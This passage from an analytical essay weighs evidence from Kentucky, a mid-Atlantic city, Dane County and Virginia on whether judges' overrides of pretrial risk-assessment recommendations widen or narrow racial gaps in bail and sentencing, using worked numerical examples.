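The gap would have been smaller if judges had followed the law's cutoff in every case. Black defendants would then have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail, according to unpublished estimates from 2023 covering about 142,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The actual gap was 9.3 points. This 6-point difference understates the effect of unequal overrides, because overrides made without regard to race would have narrowed the gap, as in the invented court. For example, if judges had granted lenient bail to half of the people recommended for it, regardless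 of race, and to nobody else, the gap would have been under 2 points.

In the same estimates, the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, a difference of about 8 points (standard error 3.5). Where the recommendation applied, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same scores. There was no consistent gap above the cutoff, where the law recommended nothing, or at any score before the law took effect. This is good evidence that the gap came from judges' responses to the recommendation. Black defendants were also less likely to face money bail than before the law, but the gap widened because white defendants gained more.

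### Between counties and within a judge's decisions

A statewide gap can grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges in both granted lenient bail to 30% of each race before the law. Judges in the whiter county then respond to the law more strongly.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail after the law, both races |
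|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge County | 95 | 5 | 50% |
| River County | 70 | 30 | 35% |
| Both counties | 165 | 35 | 44% of white, 37% of Black defendants |

The two counties together now have a gap of 6.5 points, though neither has a gap of its own. This can happen in Kentucky because the share of defendants who were Black varied widely by county. It was below 5% in more than half of the counties but above 30% in a handful.

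Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, tried to separate the two sources using 383,080 first bail decisions for male defendants from July 2009 to June 2013. About 79% of the cases involved white men and 21% Black men. The analysis measured the change in the racial gap at each risk level in three steps:

1. It compared all Black and white defendants with the same risk level.
2. It adjusted for what the judge would have heard about the charges, the defendant and his criminal record.
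3. It also allowed each judge's overall leniency to change from month to month, so that the comparison was between Black and white defendants who had the same judge at about the same time.

The second step explained little of the growth in the gap. The third explained most of it for low-risk defendants, so the gap in that group grew mainly because judges in whiter counties responded more to the law. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained after the third step. The same judge was more likely to override the recommendation for a Black man than for a white man with a similar charge and record, which was not the case before the law. Albright calls the evidence that judges interpret the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race "suggestive." The 2019 slides plot the estimates but don't give their sizes.

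The 2023 estimates give less support to this explanation. In a model where each judge can respond differently to the law, the 8-point difference between Black and white defendants shrinks by three-quarters, to about 2 points, which could be due to chance. These estimates combine low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the average could hide a gap confined to the moderate group. But in the earlier analysis, "moderate" covers somewhat different people before and after March 2011, when Kentucky changed its points scale. The 2023 estimates use only one version of the scale. Overall, the evidence that overrides widened the statewide gap is stronger than the evidence that individual judges treated similar defendants differently.

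The main results of Albright's 2025 paper on the recommendation are not divided by race, so they do not resolve the disagreement.

Differences between counties may still be related to race. In the 2023 estimates, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Judges in more diverse counties may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from public anger if a released defendant committed a crime. But these counties are also less rural, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after accounting for that. Their judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to defendants' race.

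### What "moderate risk" told the judge

Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That could explain the 2019 results, but bail records don't show how judges understood the label, only what they ordered.

The vague label could also have encouraged judges to use race as a clue to the exact score, which they did not hear. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, so a judge might have guessed that a Black defendant in the moderate band was nearer the top. Albright cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) that simplified predictions give decision-makers a reason to consider group membership.

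Suppose that 40 of 100 white moderate-risk defendants have risk scores of at least 10, compared with 60 of 100 Black ones, and that a judge wants to release only people who score below 10. If she knows only that a defendant is moderate-risk and guesses the score by race, she releases all the white defendants and none of the Black ones. She then keeps a Black man with a score of 6 in jail but releases a white man with a score of 13. If she knew the exact scores, she would release 60 white and 40 Black defendants and treat people with the same score alike. The remaining gap of 20 percentage points would come from the difference in scores, not from her guesses.

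In *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article for the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, Molyneaux (2024) proposes training judges to use the tools fairly and giving separate scores for missed court dates and new arrests. But the PSA has given Kentucky's judges separate scores since 2013, and The Intercept reports that switching to it did not change racial disparities. Training might help if individual judges treat similar defendants differently. If most of the gap comes from differences between counties, the state would do more by getting courts in Louisville and rural counties to follow the recommendation at similar rates.

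### Who got out of jail

The Kentucky results so far concern bail terms, not jail. Stevenson found no visible change in the racial gap in release after removing regional trends to account for differences between whiter and more diverse parts of the state.

This finding makes it less likely that judges in the same region began jailing many more Black defendants than similar white ones. But a defendant who borrows $500 to get out still bears a cost that one with lenient bail avoids, and a defendant whose county ignored the recommendation stays in jail whatever the cause of the difference. Removing regional trends makes sense for testing whether judges discriminate, but not for measuring how the law affected Black Kentuckians as a group.

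### The mid-Atlantic city: accurate judges and fair judges

Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller racial gaps than the tool did at the same release rate, so overrides did not narrow the gap for most judges. The roughly 10% of judges who predicted misconduct more accurately than the tool also did better on fairness.

About a third of judges narrowed the gap but only a tenth improved accuracy, so at least a fifth must have narrowed it while predicting misconduct less accurately than the tool. In the invented court, the tool would release 140 people, 10% of whom would commit misconduct. Releasing 140 people by lottery instead would produce no racial gap on average by any of the three measures, but 22% of those released would commit misconduct. Noise in a judge's decisions can therefore narrow a gap, just as information can.

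The more accurate judges in the city also tended to be fairer. If smaller gaps had come only from noise, the least accurate judges should have had the smallest gaps. Useful private information could explain the pattern, as with the judge who found 10 harmless people among the Black defendants with high scores. She reduced both the racial gap and needless detention without adding misconduct. This suggests that courts don't always have to accept less accurate predictions to get fairer decisions.

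Estimates of misconduct by race rely on fewer cases than estimates for the whole court. If errors in the extrapolation differ by race, a judge could look fairer or less fair than she is. The share of judges who were fairer than the tool is therefore probably less certain than the general conclusion that judges varied.

### A violent arrest and the next defendants

Judges in the same city became stricter for a few shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release. Over four shifts, their release rate fell by 10.0 percentage points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants, which is more direct evidence of bias.

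The racial gap suddenly widened by about 9 points, then closed again as release rates recovered. Different levels of risk could explain a steady gap, but they can't easily explain this change. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges overreacted most to defendants who resembled the people usually arrested for serious violence.

Splitting the data by race makes the estimates noisier, but the difference of 9.3 points between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be roughly 3.4 points if the groups were about equal in size, as the overall fall of 5.4 points implies, and if their errors were independent.

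Following the tool would have prevented the sudden change for the non-white defendants who came before these judges. Their scores did not depend on what another defendant had done, so the tool would have given them the same recommendation before and after the arrest. That recommendation could still have been unfair, since the scores could have been too high all along.

### Dane County: a strict tool and a more lenient judge

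The Wisconsin trial supports the claim that judges can reduce the effect of a biased tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA tended to recommend needless cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. Bail was needless if the defendant would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond, so this is a form of the third comparison. The judge rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations he saw, which spared some people from paying.

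He didn't have to consider race to have this effect. Suppose the PSA recommended cash for 40 of 100 non-white defendants and 30 of 100 white ones. A judge who rejected half of those recommendations in each group would require cash from 20 non-white defendants and 15 white ones, which would cut the gap from 10 percentage points to 5. Officials could get a similar result by raising the cutoff for recommending cash.

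The earlier analysis of the first-year cases found that showing the judge the PSA had little effect on racial differences in his decisions. If he had followed its recommendations more closely, his orders might have reflected the PSA's tendency to require needless cash bail from non-white defendants. His overrides may have prevented this, but the differences may also have changed little because the scores rarely changed his mind in cases where race and risk were related. Because the analysis covered only one judge and one year of cases, it could easily have missed a modest increase or decrease in the gap.

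### Virginia's sentencing simulation

Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia points the same way as the Dane County trial, though more weakly. Their simulation suggests that racial gaps might have grown slightly if judges had followed every recommendation the tool made. This result reflects all the judges' departures from the tool, not just their leniency toward young offenders.

The estimated increase is small and uncertain, and it comes from sentencing, not bail. The simulation also changes only the judges' compliance, but a state that required compliance could first revise the tool's cutoff or inputs, which might cancel out a small increase in the gap.

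### When overrides add bias and when they soften it

Kentucky's judges mostly overrode recommendations to release, while the Dane County judge mostly overrode recommendations for cash bail. This difference helps explain why the evidence from the two places points in opposite directions. When a tool recommends release for nearly everyone, its racial gap can't be very large, and harsh overrides applied unevenly by race can easily create a larger one. A strict tool that gives Black defendants higher scores leaves more of a gap for lenient overrides to reduce.

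The best evidence that overrides introduce bias comes from the raw and same-score comparisons in Kentucky, at least for bail terms across the state. The sudden reaction to violent arrests in the mid-Atlantic city also supports this claim. The best evidence that overrides reduce bias comes from Dane County, where the comparison covers people who would not have committed misconduct. A same-score comparison could not have detected that benefit, because its standard of fairness is the tool's own scores.

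The third comparison doesn't remove every bias either, because it usually relies on arrest data. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, some of the Black defendants counted as risky are no more dangerous than white defendants counted as harmless. Comparing the two groups at the same misconduct potential would then understate the unfairness to Black defendants, whether the judge or the tool made the decision.

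Courts can sometimes correct the tool directly. Suppose that among people who would commit no misconduct, Black defendants average one more prior arrest than white defendants. If the tool adds points for each arrest, those points will raise the Black defendants' scores more on average. Designers could estimate the difference in arrests and subtract it before calculating the score. But the adjusted tool would have to take race into account, which courts may not accept. Designers would also need reliable estimates of whether people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released.

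One possible explanation for uneven overrides is that vague risk labels lead judges to guess by race. A court could test this by randomly choosing some judges to see exact scores and showing the rest only the labels "low," "moderate" and "high." If the explanation is right, the racial gap in overrides among defendants with the same score should be smaller for the judges who see exact scores. If the gap is the same in both groups, the court would have to look for another cause, such as differences in how its branches treat all defendants.
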